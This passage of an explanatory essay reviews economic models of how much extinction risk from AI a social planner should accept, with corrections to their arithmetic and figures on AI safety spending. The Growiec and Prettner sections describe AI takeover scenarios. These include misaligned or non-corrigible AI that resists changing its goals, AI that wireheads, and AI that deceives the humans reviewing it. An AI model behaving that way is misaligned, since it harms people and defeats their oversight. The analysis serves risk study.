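If the hazard is 2% instead of 1%, the extinction risk from the first year of AI is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, while the AI still raises consumption by only 10%, so the planner never switches it on, whatever the value of γ. Jones says that both hazard rates are "completely made up", and nobody can measure the real rate well enough to tell whether it is 1% or 2%. But the planner's choice changes less abruptly between the two rates than these results suggest. With γ = 1 and a hazard of 1.5%, the planner would run the AI for just under seven years and accept a risk of about 10%.

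When utility is bounded, faster growth barely changes how long the planner would run the AI. If growth with AI were 30% rather than 10%, the planner with γ = 2, whose utility is bounded, would run it for 5 years instead of 4.5. The planner with γ = 1, whose utility is unbounded, would run it for 80 years and accept a 55% chance of extinction.

Ord takes up the disappearance of the discount rate in *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024). Philosophers and economists usually disagree about risks to the distant future because they discount it differently. Ord shows that the discount rate doesn't matter when a risky technology would multiply everyone's wellbeing by the same factor *k* at all future times. The gamble is then worth taking if the chance of survival is above 1/*k*, however many people will live. By this rule, a technology that made life ten times better would be worth up to a 90% chance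 of extinction, which Ord finds "a little disconcerting". But if utility is bounded, wealth alone can multiply wellbeing only by a limited factor. With γ = 2, that factor is at most 7/6, which justifies a risk of at most 14%.

### Should anyone switch it on at all?

The planner in Jones's second model can't stop the AI after a few years. It is either adopted for good, at a one-time risk of killing everyone, or never used. Without it, consumption still grows by 2% a year. The *risk cutoff* is the highest chance of extinction at which the planner would still use the AI:

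risk cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI).

Welfare now adds up the discounted wellbeing of a changing population. The effective discount rate, *r*, is the ordinary discount rate minus the birth rate plus the death rate, and Jones sets it at 2%. With γ = 2 and a growth rate *g*, welfare per person alive today is

7/*r* − 1/(*r* + *g*).

The first term is what the future would be worth if everyone were already at the ceiling of wellbeing, and the second is the value lost because they aren't. Without AI, welfare is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth it is about 342, and with infinite consumption it is 350. Ordinary growth would eventually bring people most of the way to the ceiling, so AI can add at most 25 to the 325. The planner would accept only a small risk of extinction for that gain.

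| What the AI brings | Cutoff, γ near 1 | Cutoff, γ = 2 | Cutoff, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30.4% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses a γ above 1.

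These cutoffs are the same in both 2023 drafts, but the final figures differ slightly. Jones's (2025) talk *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* summarises the published article and gives a cutoff of 33% for γ = 1 and 2% or less for a γ of 2 or 3. If AI also halves the death rate, the cutoff for γ = 3 rises to 25%. The pattern is the same, but the drafts' 4.9% for γ = 2 now looks too high.

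The difference matters because many estimates of the risk fall in this range. The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. If that were a one-time risk, a planner with γ = 2 would accept it for 10% growth under the draft cutoff and reject it under the later one. The planner would accept the superforecasters' 0.38% under either cutoff. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% would be too high under both, unless AI also made people live much longer.

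### Why do longer lives count for so much?

Halving the death rate raises the cutoff for γ = 3 from 1.9% to 26.5%, far more than infinite consumption does. Extra consumption adds less and less to the well-being of people who are already rich, but they still want to avoid dying. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". A person whose yearly chance of dying is *m* from ordinary causes and δ from an AI catastrophe survives *T* years with probability exp(−(δ + *m*)*T*), so only the sum of the two risks matters to that person.

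The effect is this large because a lower death rate reduces the discount rate. Jones assumes that AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The effective discount rate then falls from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A planner would accept up to a 25% risk of extinction for that gain. Faster growth adds little. With γ = 2, the formula gives a cutoff of about 26% for halving the death rate even if consumption keeps growing by only 2% a year.

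Some of this gain comes from extra people. The 2023 model keeps the birth rate the same, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever.

A later version of the model mostly avoids the problem. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024), an essay for the Effective Altruism movement, explains that this version separates how society discounts future generations from how people discount their own later years. Someone who discounts their own future by 1% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of dying values their life at 50 years of present wellbeing. If the chance of dying halves, the figure rises to about 67 years. The gain is again a third, so the cutoff is again about 25%, but here the gain comes from each person's own longer life.

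The argument therefore holds if its premise is true, but the premise is very strong. AI would have to double life expectancy, and there would have to be no safer way to get the same medicine. If a less dangerous AI could cure cancer and heart disease, people wouldn't have to risk extinction for those cures.

### Is extinction worse than everyone facing the same risk?

Jones's planner is indifferent between the certain death of 10% of the population and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Either way, each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones acknowledges that many people think the two cases are different, and that treating them differently could lower the cutoffs.

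The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known argument for treating extinction differently from a catastrophe that leaves survivors in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and thought that losing the final 1% would be much worse than losing the first 99%. If 1% survived, they could rebuild, and their descendants might live for millions of years.

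Jones's planner counts future generations, but in his second model, the death of 10% of people permanently leaves the population 10% smaller than it would have been, because it grows at the same rate as before from a lower starting point. Real populations have often recovered from plagues and wars. Suppose wellbeing per person stays constant and the gap in population closes by 2% a year. At an effective discount rate of 2%, the deaths then reduce total future welfare by 5%, half as much as a 10% chance of extinction. At a discount rate of 0.1%, they reduce it by about 0.5%, or a twentieth as much. So even a planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing should consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and the difference grows as the discount rate falls.

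Parfit's argument would not persuade a planner who cares only about people alive today. They might even prefer the gamble to the plague, since extinction would leave no survivors to grieve. But most people care about what happens after they die, particularly to their children. The value of a statistical life mostly leaves this out, because it is estimated from choices about individual risks, such as accepting a dangerous job, where workers can expect their families to survive them.

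If people would pay twice as much to avoid dying along with everyone they love as to avoid only their own death, a year of life would be worth 12 years of consumption instead of 6. The harm from a 1% hazard would then exceed the benefit of 10% growth, and the planner in the first model would never use the AI, even with γ = 1.

### What about future generations?

In the second model, unlike the first, the cutoff depends on the discount rate. A planner who discounts less gives more weight to the distant future, when people would be rich even without AI. With γ above 1 and no change in mortality, the cutoff falls towards zero as the effective discount rate does. At an effective rate of 0.55%, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of at most 3.1% with γ = 2, or 0.9% with γ = 3.

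If AI also halves the death rate, the result reverses and the cutoff rises to 91% for both planners. The effective discount rate falls from 0.55% to 0.05%, which makes the future worth about eleven times as much. Much of this increase comes from the population growing half a percentage point faster forever, so it would be unwise to treat the figure as a case for risking extinction to lengthen lives.

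Jones gives another example without endless growth. If the same number of people are born every year and their lives become twice as long, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk. Jones's earlier draft of *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) has a similar case in which the world lasts 10,000 years and the highest acceptable risk approaches 50%.

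These results depend on there being room for the extra people, on Earth or wherever people live by then. If there is room for only a fixed number, longer lives mean fewer births and the total number of years lived stays the same, so a planner who only adds up years of wellbeing gains nothing. People alive today would still want the extra years, and whether to take the risk would depend on how much weight they get compared with people not yet born.

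Population growth has a similar effect in the first model. Houlden shows that if AI also makes the population grow at a rate *n*, the planner should stop when *v*(*c*) = *g*/(δ − *n*). Growth of 0.5% a year would offset half of a 1% hazard. The planner with γ = 2 would then run the AI for 11 years instead of 4.5, at a risk of about 10%. If *n* were as large as δ, another year of AI would always seem worthwhile.

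Houlden points out that this is a general problem with maximising expected welfare. A planner who does so should accept a gamble with a 50% chance of extinction and a 50% chance of slightly more than doubling total welfare, and should accept it again each time it is offered. After ten such gambles, humanity's chance of survival would be less than one in a thousand. Someone who finds this absurd has reason to distrust the method when it recommends large gambles, including the 33% and 91% in Jones's papers.

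### Is the utility function right?

The cautious results also have a weakness. With γ = 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, which falls to zero when consumption is a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, it reaches zero at about $11,000. Billions of people live on less than that, and it is absurd to conclude that they would be better off dead. Jones cites a related warning from Rosen that a year of life can't be worth less than a year's consumption, since people would give up all their consumption to stay alive and consume. With γ = 1, wellbeing doesn't reach zero until consumption falls to about $100 a year, so the most plausible function for the poor is also the one under which the biggest gambles are worth taking.

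This shows that one simple curve, fitted to one number for the United States, can't describe everyone. The value γ = 2 may still be right for people who are already rich, and their wellbeing is what matters when considering the benefits of making them richer.

AI might also raise the ceiling. Houlden reports an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that someone with unlimited wealth today can live better than someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago, because people have since invented new medicines, foods and devices. AI would presumably invent more. If the ceiling were 8 with AI and 7 without it, the cutoff for infinite consumption with γ = 2 would rise from 7.1% to almost 19%. The low cutoffs therefore depend on the assumption that AI won't lead to anything fundamentally better than what money can already buy.

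Growiec and Prettner (2025) raise a different objection in *The Economics of p(doom)*, although they use the same type of function. Economists often estimate γ from ordinary financial decisions, such as how much people save to keep their consumption even over their lives. In these models, γ also determines how much extinction risk humanity should accept and how much a rich future generation's gains should count. Someone who dislikes ups and downs in income could reasonably have quite different views on extinction. Growiec and Prettner therefore advise caution about their own results.

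### Who would accept the gamble?

Jones's planner decides for people who all consume the same amount and have the same γ. Real people differ in both, so they would disagree about how long to run the AI. Suppose AI made everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% risk of extinction each year, and everyone had γ = 2. Someone with half the average American's consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years. Someone with twice the average would not want to switch it on, because a year of their life is already worth 13 years of their consumption.

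In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones says that poorer countries might accept more risk for this reason. He also thinks that the entrepreneurs who build AI may be more willing to gamble than the average person. This is a problem even if they aren't reckless, because, as Jones notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), AI companies don't bear the full consequences of the risks they impose on everyone else.

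Everyone in the model also gets an equal share of the gains. If most people's share of income collapsed, as it does in several gradual scenarios, they would face the same risk of death for a much smaller benefit, so their cutoffs for acceptable risk would be lower.

### All at once, or not at all?

In both models, all the extinction risk comes at the start. In reality, the danger might build up over decades, or the AI might kill everyone long after people began to enjoy its benefits. Either would change how much a planner should give up to avoid the risk.

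Houlden changes the first model by spreading the risk over the years the AI runs and letting consumption grow by 2% a year when it is off. With risk aversion γ near 1, 10% growth under AI and a 1% hazard, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. With higher risk aversion, the AI may not be worth using at all. The main reason is that consumption now grows even without AI, so AI adds 8 percentage points of growth rather than 10, and extinction would destroy a future that was going to get richer anyway.

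The discount rate matters again in this version, because AI no longer multiplies wellbeing by the same factor at all times. At a discount rate of 1% or less, even a planner with γ = 1 would never switch the AI on.

The choice between a dangerous AI and no AI is also artificial. Ord remarks that someone dying of thirst might pay a million dollars for a bottle of water, but that this would be a bad deal if a nearby shop sold the same bottle for a dollar. Similarly, a planner might accept a 4% risk if there were no other way to get the benefits, but should refuse it if a few years of safety research could reduce it to 1%. Jones agrees that it may be best to wait while the risk is still falling. His cutoffs apply once people can't reduce the danger any further.

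## What if extinction comes late or the risk builds up?

In Jones's models, all the danger comes at the start. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a 2025 paper that Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner revised in April 2026, also calculates how much delayed or slowly rising danger a social planner should accept in return for faster growth. With γ above 1, the planner accepts very little, largely because of the value the model assigns to a year of life.

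### Two paths to doom

Growiec and Prettner start from a tree with four questions. Does transformative AI arrive within the period considered (probability *p*₁)? If it arrives, does it take over (*p*₂)? If it takes over, is it misaligned from the start (*p*₃)? And if it starts out aligned, does it fail to be corrigible (*p*₄)? Doom follows either from bad goals or from good goals that the AI doesn't correct when it should:

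p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄.

If all four probabilities are 0.5, the first path has a 12.5% chance and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%.

In this tree people have already lost the power to correct the AI's goals, so a corrigible AI has to correct its own goals. It must revise its idea of what is good for people as it learns more, and still care about them after each software upgrade. Suppose a well-meaning AI causes fast economic growth that turns out to cause severe climate change. A corrigible AI would change course, but one with fixed goals would resist changing.

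The formula is too pessimistic because it treats every AI that can't correct itself as fatal. Such an AI would never need correcting if its goals were right and stayed right. If only half of these AIs ever faced a problem that required new goals, the second path in the example would have a 3% chance and the total would be about 16%.

A planner can learn more from the tree than from a single p(doom), because similar chances of doom can accompany very different chances of a good outcome. Growiec and Prettner call the best outcome *cornucopia*, in which an AI takes over with good goals that stay good. The table shows three of the sets of numbers they chose to match well-known estimates, and the chance of cornucopia each implies.

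| View | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Doom | Cornucopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No idea about anything | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| AI will come, but people will probably keep control | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
| AI will probably take over and be good | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

Doom is three times as likely as cornucopia in the first row, while cornucopia is four times as likely as doom in the third. The numbers are only illustrative, because Growiec and Prettner knew of no expert estimates of the four probabilities. Carlsmith's chain of premises covers many of the same possibilities, but it has no separate step for an AI that takes over with good goals and goes wrong later.

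### Five ways an AI in charge could fail

Growiec and Prettner describe five failures and what each does to *M*(*t*), the probability that humanity is still alive *t* years after the takeover.

1. *The AI doesn't care about people.* It takes the energy and materials they need, and *M* drops to zero at the takeover or soon afterwards.
2. *Its measure of human welfare is too narrow.* The measure leaves out something people need, as with the AI that produced food until there was no water. People survive until the missing good runs out, and then *M* drops to zero.
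3. *Its measure is too wide.* The measure counts things other than human consumption, such as the electricity that robots use, so the AI can score well without any humans. *M* stays at 1 until the AI finds that it would do better without people, and then drops to zero.
4. *Side effects build up.* Growth slowly raises the danger of war, engineered disease, pollution or despair among people who no longer have any say in their world. *M* declines gradually.
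5. *The AI stops working.* It might find a way to give itself unlimited reward without doing its job, which researchers call *wireheading*. People would then depend on machines that they couldn't operate. *M* falls at that moment, though not necessarily to zero, because survivors might rebuild with simpler technology.

Even an AI that wanted to serve people would have to decide how to combine their interests. If it maximised total wellbeing, it might fill the world with people whose lives were barely worth living. If it maximised average wellbeing, it might keep the population small through birth control or killing. If it cared only about the worst-off person, it would take from the rich until everyone had the same. Growiec and Prettner conclude that many people could hate the future a broadly aligned AI made for them.

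### Risk that rises with consumption

To model the fourth failure, Growiec and Prettner assume that the hazard rate rises with the logarithm of consumption:

*m*(*t*) = ε × log *C*(*t*).

Here *C* is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive, and ε sets how dangerous growth is. When consumption grows exponentially, its logarithm rises in a straight line. If consumption starts at 1 and grows at a rate *g*, the hazard after *t* years is ε*gt*. The accumulated hazard is ε*gt*²/2, the chance of surviving that long is exp(−ε*gt*²/2), and averaging over all possible dates of extinction gives

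expected lifespan of humanity = √(π/(2ε*g*)).

Suppose ε is 0.001 and consumption grows by 30% a year. The hazard is 0.3% a year after ten years and 3% a year after a hundred. Humanity's expected lifespan is √(π/0.0006), or about 72 years, and its chance of surviving a century is 22%. With growth of 1.75% and the same ε, the expected lifespan would be about 300 years. Faster growth shortens the expected lifespan because people sooner reach each level of wealth and the danger that goes with it.

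The 72-year estimate is too high because it assumes the hazard starts at zero, but people today already consume more than they need to survive, so the hazard would start above zero. If consumption starts at 47,000 times subsistence, the figure that reproduces the paper's tables, the hazard starts at about 1.1% a year and the expected lifespan is about 47 years.

Some side effects could also rise much faster than a logarithm. If energy use grew by 30% a year from today's level, waste heat after 28 years would be enough to warm the Earth by about 40°C. Making machines more efficient would delay this, and moving industry into space could prevent it, but an AI with fixed goals might have no reason to do either.

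Growiec and Prettner assume that such an AI would spend nothing on reducing the danger. This is the main difference from the models of Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, in which people stay in charge and spend more on safety as they get richer.

### What would the planner accept?

Growiec and Prettner's planner compares two futures. Without a takeover, consumption grows by 1.75% a year forever and AI poses no danger of extinction. With a takeover, it grows much faster, but AI may kill everyone. For growth of 30%, a discount rate of 3% and γ = 1.5, the planner prefers the takeover under these conditions:

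- If extinction is certain, it must come at least 196 years after the takeover.
- If the whole risk falls at the moment of takeover, *p*₃ must be below 0.0028, or 0.28%.
- If there is a 0.003% risk at the takeover and an AI that fails to be corrigible kills everyone 50 years later, *p*₄ must be below 1.2%.
- If the hazard keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts.

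The first three limits are the same limit applied to extinction at different dates. At a discount rate of 3%, the wellbeing that people would enjoy after year 196 is worth about 0.28% of the total, so certain extinction in that year is as bad as a 0.28% chance of extinction today. Wellbeing after year 50 is worth 22% of the total, so the planner can accept a risk of about 0.28%/0.22, or a little over 1.2%, that everyone dies then.

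The 196-year figure depends as much on the discount rate as on anything about AI. At 0.2%, the lowest rate that Growiec and Prettner consider, the same formula gives about 3,600 years. A planner who didn't discount at all would not accept certain extinction at any date, because an endless future is worth more than one that ends. Deaths in year 196 seem tolerable only because of discounting, since the people alive then would lose as much as people killed today.

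The "never" for rising risk is slightly exaggerated. By the paper's formula, the planner would accept an ε of about 0.000004, or a hazard of 0.004% in the first year. Growiec and Prettner also try a hazard that rises towards a ceiling instead of rising forever. Their planner accepts a ceiling of about 0.009% a year (1 in 11,000), close to the upper limit that researchers put on natural extinction risk.

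With γ = 1, where utility has no upper bound, the planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction. The formula also implies that this planner would accept everyone's certain death after about 42 years, by which time consumption would be 300,000 times today's. Growiec and Prettner don't recommend this. They see low values of γ partly as a description of how the decision might actually be made, with a few unusually bold company leaders choosing for everyone, perhaps because they fear their competitors.

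These limits apply to the risk of doom *given a takeover*, which can be much higher than p(doom). To match the superforecasters' p(doom) of 0.38%, Growiec and Prettner use a 2% chance of takeover and a 19% chance of doom if it happens. The planner's limit of 0.28% therefore applies to the 19%, not the 0.38%.

Their calculations also set wellbeing after doom at zero, as if everyone died, although they use "doom" to cover permanent disempowerment too. If some disempowered people went on living well, the planner could accept a higher risk of misalignment.

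### Why do they accept so much less risk than Jones?

For γ = 2, the draft of Jones's paper gives a risk cutoff of 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner's model gives about 0.001%, roughly 4,000 times lower. The two utility functions have the same shape, and most of the gap comes from a single number.

Jones sets the value of a year of life at six years of consumption, whereas Growiec and Prettner set wellbeing to zero at subsistence and derive the value of life from that. With γ = 1.5, wellbeing is 2(1 − 1/√*C*), and a year of life is worth 2(√*C* − 1) years of consumption. If *C* starts at 47,000, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year, compared with Jones's $250,000. With γ = 2, it would be worth 47,000 years of consumption, or almost $1.9 billion.

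Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. The figure is so high because, with γ = 1.5, people who consume 47,000 times what they need to survive already have 99.5% of the maximum possible wellbeing. Even infinite wealth could hardly improve their lives, so almost no risk is worth taking for it.

The 47,000 is probably in dollars. Growiec and Prettner say they start from today's consumption, and the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real personal consumption expenditures per capita* (2024) puts American consumption in early 2024 at $46,576 per person, in 2017 prices. Using that number without dividing it by the cost of subsistence means assuming that a person can survive on one dollar a year. If subsistence cost $500 a year, a year of life would be worth about 17 years of consumption, and the planner with γ = 1.5 would accept an immediate risk of about 6%.

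Neither paper puts Jones's value of life into Growiec and Prettner's model, but the calculation is short. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, wellbeing is 7 − 1/*C*. Discounted at 3%, the two futures are worth

- without a takeover: 7/0.03 − 1/(0.03 + 0.0175) = 212.3;
- with a takeover and no extinction: 7/0.03 − 1/(0.03 + 0.3) = 230.3.

The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 212.3/230.3, or about 8%. The table gives the results for both values of γ.

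| γ | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 430 (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 1.5 | 6 (Jones) | 16% | 63 years |
| 2 | 47,000 (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.001% | 379 years |
| 2 | 6 (Jones) | 8% | 85 years |

The 8% is higher than Jones's own 4.9% because Growiec and Prettner assume faster growth with AI, slower growth without it and a higher discount rate.

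The change is big enough to reverse decisions. With γ = 1.5, a 10% risk of extinction at the takeover and a further 10% risk 50 years later, Growiec and Prettner's planner would refuse, but the recalculated planner would accept. Doubling the value of a year of life to 12, to allow for a special dread of extinction, would lower the 16% to 9%. Lowering it below 1% would take a value in the hundreds.

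Growiec and Prettner's treatment of medical progress also makes the planner too cautious. Jones found that the planner would accept far more risk if AI halved the death rate. Growiec and Prettner liken this benefit to AI reducing the risk of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids and pandemics, and reply that this background risk is tiny compared with the risk from AI. The background risk of extinction probably is that small, but ordinary deaths are common. If halving the death rate lowered the discount rate in their model from 3% to 2.5%, the planner with γ = 1.5 would accept a risk of about 17% instead of 0.28%, even with a year of life worth 430 years of consumption.

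### Does explosive growth require a takeover?

The planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* can't have explosive growth without a takeover. In the paper's model, all production needs both *hardware*, which is anything that performs physical actions, and *software*, which is the instructions for those actions, whether from people's minds or from programs. More of one is little use without more of the other.

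As long as people supply some essential part of the thinking, output can grow only as fast as their work becomes more productive. Once programs can do all of it, each new computer adds to the thinking as well as to physical capacity, so output can grow as fast as people or machines can build computers and robots. Growiec and Prettner put that growth rate at 20–30% a year, the historical pace of Moore's Law, and assume that energy won't run short.

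Managers, generals and politicians also do essential thinking. If they kept making decisions at human speed, they would slow everything else down. Growiec and Prettner infer that growth can explode only if AI makes those decisions too, and that this amounts to a takeover.

Jones assumes 10% growth, or even infinite consumption, without a takeover. Growiec and Prettner also expect transformative AI to raise growth somewhat if people stay in charge, but they still use 1.75% for that case in their calculations. If the economy could grow by 10% a year under human control, there would be less to gain from a takeover. The planner with γ = 1.5 would then accept a risk of only 0.1%, or about 5% with Jones's value of life, so the 1.75% assumption isn't cautious enough.

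Automating decisions also doesn't necessarily lead to a takeover. Growiec and Prettner define a takeover as a state in which people can no longer interfere, but someone who delegates a decision can often take it back. A government could let AI run its ministries all year and then review the results and the AI's goals. Even if the whole economy stood still for one month in twelve during the review, growth would fall only from 30% to about 27.5%. Human judgement would slow growth severely only if people had to approve decisions one at a time. The review would be worthless, though, if people couldn't understand what they were reviewing or if the AI deceived them.

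Competition gives Growiec and Prettner a better argument. A company or country that skipped the month of review would get ahead, so its rivals would have to skip it too, just as firms in the production web have to automate or close. This is a good reason to expect a takeover where nobody can enforce common rules. But their social planner chooses for everyone, so it could order the review.

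## How much is it worth spending to reduce the risk?

If companies are going to build dangerous AI anyway, society still has to decide how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) concludes that in most of the cases he considers, the United States could justify spending at least 1% of its GDP on this safety work every year, even if Americans cared only about people alive today.

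### The rough calculation

US government agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000). The benefit is the chance of perhaps forty more years of life, so it makes sense to spread the cost. If the danger will come within ten to twenty years, people could pay 5–10% of their income each year until then. This is an upper limit because it assumes the money would remove the whole risk.

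Americans made a sacrifice of this size during the Covid-19 pandemic. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, they gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly by staying home and closing businesses. Jones thinks the risk from AI is at least as high.

A country's response to an emergency isn't necessarily the right one, and Jones accepts that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow used early estimates of the death rate, 0.44%, and found that avoiding the pandemic would have been worth 28% of GDP. Covid-19 also killed mostly old people, so an equal risk of extinction would mean many more expected years of life lost. On the other hand, people who stayed at home in 2020 were protecting themselves from a disease that was filling the hospitals, but staying at home wouldn't protect anyone from a misaligned AI.

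### How the model works

In Jones's model, people spend a share *s* of GDP on safety throughout a dangerous period. At the end of it, AI either kills everyone or stops being a threat. Four numbers describe the danger:

- δ₀, the risk of extinction if nobody spends anything (1% in the baseline);
- φ, the share of that risk that money could ever remove (half);
- ξ, the share of the removable risk that one whole year's GDP would remove (half);
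- *T*, the length of the dangerous period (ten years).

Spending a share *s* for *T* years uses up *sT* years of GDP, so

risk after spending = δ₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(*sT*)].

In the baseline, spending a year's GDP cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP cuts it to 0.625%, and no amount of money can get it below 0.5%.

People should keep spending until the next dollar would do them as much good in the shops as it does in saving lives. Jones writes this first-order condition as

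*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × value of remaining life.

Here δ is the risk at the chosen level of spending, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is measured in years of consumption, and is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and average consumption is $56,000 a year. With what Jones considers cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of GDP.

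Sometimes even the first dollar isn't worth spending. Jones works this out from people's *willingness to pay* to get rid of all the removable risk. After ten years, a 40-year-old American would have about 30 years left, worth about 120 years of consumption today. Removing half of a 1% risk is therefore worth 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6 years of income. In Jones's approximation, the best spending is zero if

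ξ × *T* × willingness to pay < 1.

In the baseline, the left-hand side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is worthwhile. If the risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were a fifth as large, the best amount to spend would be zero.

### Jones's results

The best amount to spend in the baseline is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The table shows the results when one assumption changes.

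| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2% |

Since nobody knows the right values, Jones also ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. He drew 10 million combinations, with every value in each range equally likely: a risk of 0–2%, a removable share of 0–100%, an effectiveness of 0–99%, a life worth $5–15 million, and a dangerous period of 5–20 years. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the draws and zero in 33%. When Jones raised the upper limit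 on the risk to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of draws in which it was best to spend nothing fell to 13%.

The 65% shows only that the result holds under many different assumptions. Jones chose these ranges himself, so the 65% is not the probability that spending 1% of GDP would be right.

All these figures ignore people not yet born. When Jones adds one future generation as large as today's population, and counts each of its lives as worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, the optimal level of spending rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The average in the simulation rises to 18.4%.

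Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on reducing the risk than governments do now. They think governments shouldn't base the case on future generations. If the distant future counted for as much as some philosophers think, governments ought to reduce the risk even if that required extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and voters would not accept that.

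### Does the arithmetic work?

Jones's baseline fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending a year's GDP would cost $85,000 per person and cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person, so even one such purchase isn't worthwhile. Yet optimal spending in the model totals 1.58 years of GDP over the decade. That is also far more than the 0.6 years of income that people would pay to remove *all* the removable risk.

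The cause seems to be a mix-up of units. The model measures income in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years of consumption, which makes life look ten times too valuable compared with income. The rough calculation avoids this mistake because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years.

With consistent units, *T* no longer appears in the condition for zero spending. The left-hand side falls from 3 to 0.3, and optimal spending in the baseline is zero. Under the exact formula, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 2.4%. The table compares the two versions for a ten-year period.

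| Risk if nobody spends anything | Jones's units | Consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (superforecasters in 2022) | 5% of GDP a year | 0 |
| 1% (baseline) | 16% | 0 |
| 1%, counting one future generation | 30% | 5% |
| 3% (AI experts in 2022) | 27% | 3% |
| 10% (a little below Hubinger's estimate) | 40% | 16% |

The forecasts from 2022 covered the period to 2100, so treating them as ten-year risks exaggerates how much they justify.

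By a rough calculation, the correction also reduces the share of simulation draws that justify any spending from 67% to about 15%, or to about 50% if the risk can be as high as 10%. Jones's claim that spending 1% of GDP is justified in most cases therefore doesn't hold for his main range of risks. The case for heavy spending then depends on either a risk of several per cent or some concern for future generations, both of which many people would accept.

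### How much do people spend now?

*The Precipice* estimated that $10–50 million was spent on reducing AI risk in 2020, according to *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. Spending has grown quickly since. The figures for the main donors in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice because donors fund one another, and the 2026 total includes an estimated $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November.

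More than half of the total comes from one donor, Coefficient Giving. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the foundation committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

These totals leave out most government spending and whatever AI companies spend on their own safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). But safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model (IT之家, *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), so the 6% doesn't measure the company's total safety effort.

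One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. That is nearly 170 times what donors expect to give in 2026. In an August 2025 talk, Jones said it was straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, about a third of that one per cent. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) found a much larger gap, with Jones's figures 3,000 to 15,000 times actual spending ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). But it put 2024 spending at just over $100 million, which must be too low because Coefficient Giving alone committed more.

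Goldman Sachs (2026) expects AI-related investment worldwide to reach $1 trillion in 2026, more than 500 times the donors' total for safety.

### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Nobody has measured how much another billion dollars spent on AI safety reduces the risk. Jones's figure of 50% for the effectiveness of spending a year's GDP is a guess, and other models also have to assume a figure. For example, Gan (2026) assumes one in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* when calculating that extra safety research would cut a 25% risk of catastrophe to 14%.

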